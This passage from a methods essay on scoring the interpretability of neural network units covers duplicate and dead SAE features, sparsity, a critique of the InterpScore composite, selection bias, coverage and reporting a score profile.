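| Monosemanticity | Each unit represents one concept | Description tests such as DAME |
| No dead units | Every unit is active on some inputs | Share of units that are almost never active |
| Sparsity per input | Few units are active on any one input | Number of active units |

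All but the last follow from the ideal of a one-to-one match between units and concepts. A set chosen for study, such as a circuit fragment, can't be expected to cover every concept in the layer, but it can still contain duplicates and dead units.

Duplicates can be hard to recognise from their descriptions. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their output directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and when Zhang and Wang added either direction to the model's activations, the word "aim" became more likely by a similar amount. The two features are almost never active at the same position, so a reader would probably count two concepts from descriptions of their inputs, but might count one from descriptions of their effects. Dominant features had a median of 1.64 times as many such near-duplicates as the average active feature.

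Sparsity per input matters because a reader who wants to explain how a layer processes a sentence has to go through the descriptions of the units that are active on it. If each description takes five seconds to read, ten active features take less than a minute. In one group of SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, a median of 691 features were active per input. Reading those descriptions would take almost an hour, and the reader would still have to work out how they fit together.

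A simple count of active features can exaggerate the problem, since many of them may contribute almost nothing. Zhang and Wang therefore also count how many features it takes to reach 75% or 95% of the total activation. If six features have activations of 50, 30, 10, 5, 3 and 2, two are enough for 75% and four for 95%. Forcing fewer features to be active shortens the reader's list but may make them depend more on the descriptions of the most frequent features. In SAEs for GPT-2, the ten most frequent features were more dominant under stricter sparsity in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary size.

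### InterpScore, a published composite

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, proposes a composite score for single neurons called InterpScore. The work is a master's thesis from EPFL in Lausanne and the Kreiman Lab at Harvard Medical School, dated August 29, 2025. InterpScore is the plain average of four components:

- *Selectivity* estimates the probability that the neuron is more active on an image of the concept than on another image.
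- *Causal impact* measures how much the model's output vector changes when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled.
- *Robustness* measures how little the neuron's average activation changes when images are noisy, scrambled or adversarially altered, using only images that people still recognise.
- *Human consistency* is the share of strongly activating images, natural and synthetic, that people recognise as showing the concept.

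Bocini tested it on ten neurons from one layer of a CLIP model, with 110 online participants. The table shows four of them.

| Concept | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
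| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

Selectivity is almost exactly 1 for all ten neurons, so it can't distinguish between them. The thesis's main argument for a composite score is that the other components can. But weighting the components equally doesn't give them equal influence. Human consistency varies most between neurons, and its correlation with the final score is 0.86. The result also depends heavily on whether the four components are averaged or multiplied. The average for fire is 1.7 times that for puppies, while the product is about 44 times as large.

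The combined score also has no null baseline, which is a more basic problem. A neuron that responds equally to all images would have a selectivity of 0.5, and its robustness could be close to 1. Even with no causal impact and no human consistency, it would score about 0.375, more than the puppies neuron.

To validate the score, Bocini checked whether the average of three components predicted the fourth, human consistency. The reported rank correlation is 0.33, with a p-value of 0.347, so the result is compatible with no relationship. Recalculating the correlation from the published values for the ten neurons gives about 0.09. The thesis also reports a strong trade-off between causal impact and robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but the same published values give 0.02. These discrepancies need an explanation before anyone relies on the validation.

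Repeating the calculation with a second random seed changed InterpScore by an average of only 0.003. The arithmetic is therefore repeatable for these neurons and their assigned concepts, but the repeat run didn't test whether a labelling method would assign the same concepts again. Bocini recommends reporting the four components alongside the composite and describes the equal weights as a pragmatic default.

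### Choosing the units before scoring them

All ten neurons in Bocini's study had high selectivity because Bocini selected them partly for that. Choosing *S* for its high measured scores raises its average, both because the chosen units tend to have higher true scores and because their measurement errors tend to be positive. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units whose true scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and measurement adds errors of the same size. The 50 units with the highest measured scores will average about 0.79. If the same 50 are measured again on new inputs, they will average about 0.65.

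The difference between 0.79 and 0.65 is due to luck, and scoring the units on new inputs removes it. This luck is one reason why lists of the top-scoring units are so unstable. The remaining difference between 0.65 and 0.50 is real. These units are better described than most, so they are a poor guide to the layer as a whole.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) kept selection and testing apart by using 60% of its data to train SAEs, 20% to assign concepts and pick features, and the last 20% to test them. Another approach is to control the number of false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who searches 32,000 features for sentiment and finds hundreds that seem relevant. It uses a statistical method called knockoffs, which creates artificial features that are correlated with one another like the real ones but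 have no link of their own to the task. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its artificial counterpart.

About 25% of the highly active features passed. The paper concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but may miss real ones.

The concept library also needs to be fixed in advance. *ConceptTracer* (2026) defines a neuron's selectivity for a concept as the strength of its association with that concept, divided by the sum of its associations with every concept in the library. If the associations are 0.3 for "dog", 0.2 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "grass", the selectivity for "dog" is 0.50. Removing "wolf" from the library raises it to 0.75, although the neuron hasn't changed. *ConceptTracer* notes that smaller concept sets tend to give higher values.

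Researchers can choose *S* without looking at the scores by taking a random sample, every unit in a circuit fragment, or every unit above a stated influence on the output. They should also set a target in advance for coverage, the share of the layer's activity that *S* accounts for, because otherwise they could easily raise the score by dropping difficult units. A high score means little without coverage, as an extreme example from physics shows. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* considers a "simplified model" that replaces every state of a chaotic system with zero. This model predicts its own future perfectly because nothing ever changes, and it passed a standard test on 124 of 129 systems. It failed every time on a further test of whether it preserved anything about the original system.

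Coverage can also mislead if one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but almost all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Reporting coverage both with and without the dominant direction is therefore more informative.

### From the set to the rest of the model

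Suppose units A, B and C supply 2% of their layer's activation, and nobody has scored the other units. The activation-weighted score for the set is 0.24, but the score for the whole layer could be anything from less than 0.01 to more than 0.98, depending on the remaining 98%. A random sample gives a better estimate. If 50 randomly chosen units average 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average for all units in the layer is probably within 0.07 of 0.43. This estimate doesn't cover other layers, or whatever an SAE leaves out of its reconstruction.

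Even complete coverage would leave the interactions between units unknown. For example, one unit might detect praise and another negation, both with perfect scores. We still couldn't tell from their descriptions whether the model treats "not good" as praise, criticism or something in between, because that depends on how later layers combine the two units. Fifty units form 1,225 pairs, not counting larger groups. Units can also have poor individual scores even though they represent a concept clearly as a group. Testing interactions means changing several units at once and comparing the effect with the sum of their separate effects.

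A high score doesn't establish what a single unit does either. The study of null controls labelled each SAE feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. It then took the most strongly associated features from four layers of Pythia models and switched them off on new data. For 45% of these features, the loss rose significantly more where their token came next than elsewhere, compared with only 0.5% of control features that were active about equally often. The association is clearly informative, but more than half of the selected features had no confirmed effect specific to their label. Some may have effects too small for this test to detect, and for others the model may have the same information elsewhere.

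### One number or a profile

A single number doesn't show which component is weak. A unit with a fit of 0.9, a stability of 0.3 and a usability of 0.9 has the same product, 0.24, as a unit with a fit of 0.3 and a stability and usability of 0.9. The first unit's label may only need a larger probing dataset, but the second's probably needs a better concept, which more data of the same kind won't supply.

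The components of a combined score can also trade off against each other. Across 246 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between how completely an SAE preserved the model's predictions and how well language models could describe its features. Among the SAEs with the smallest dictionaries, the correlation was −0.88. A composite of the two measures could stay the same while an SAE improved on one and worsened on the other, and which SAE scored highest would depend on the weights.

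A high score for descriptions also does not predict success at every task. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* measured how much better SAEs steered a model when researchers selected which features to use. The rank correlation between this improvement and the SAEs' interpretability scores was −0.07, so the scores did not help predict it.

A single number is still useful. Someone with 100,000 features needs an order to inspect them in, and someone comparing training methods needs to know which did better. Readers who get only a profile will also combine its entries themselves, with weights they may not notice. An explicit formula at least lets others check the weights and try different ones.

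A composite is therefore most useful as the last line of a profile. For the invented set, the profile could look like this.

| Item | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Rule for choosing *S* | Every unit in one layer above a stated influence on the output |
| Coverage | 2% of the layer's activation |
| Fit, average and range | 0.63 (0.40 to 0.80) |
| Stability, average and range | 0.78 (0.50 to 0.95) |
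| Usability, average and range | 0.73 (0.50 to 0.90) |
| Illustrative score | 0.43 with equal weights, 0.24 by activation |

The profile should also name the metric, null, library, probing dataset and readers, and give margins of error, which can be large. If 30 people each made one two-choice prediction for unit C, its usability of 0.50 would have a 95% margin of about 0.31. Its product of 0.10 could then range from 0.04 to 0.16, even if its fit and stability were known exactly. Because unit C carries 70% of the weight, the activation-weighted score could range from about 0.20 to 0.28 from that uncertainty alone.
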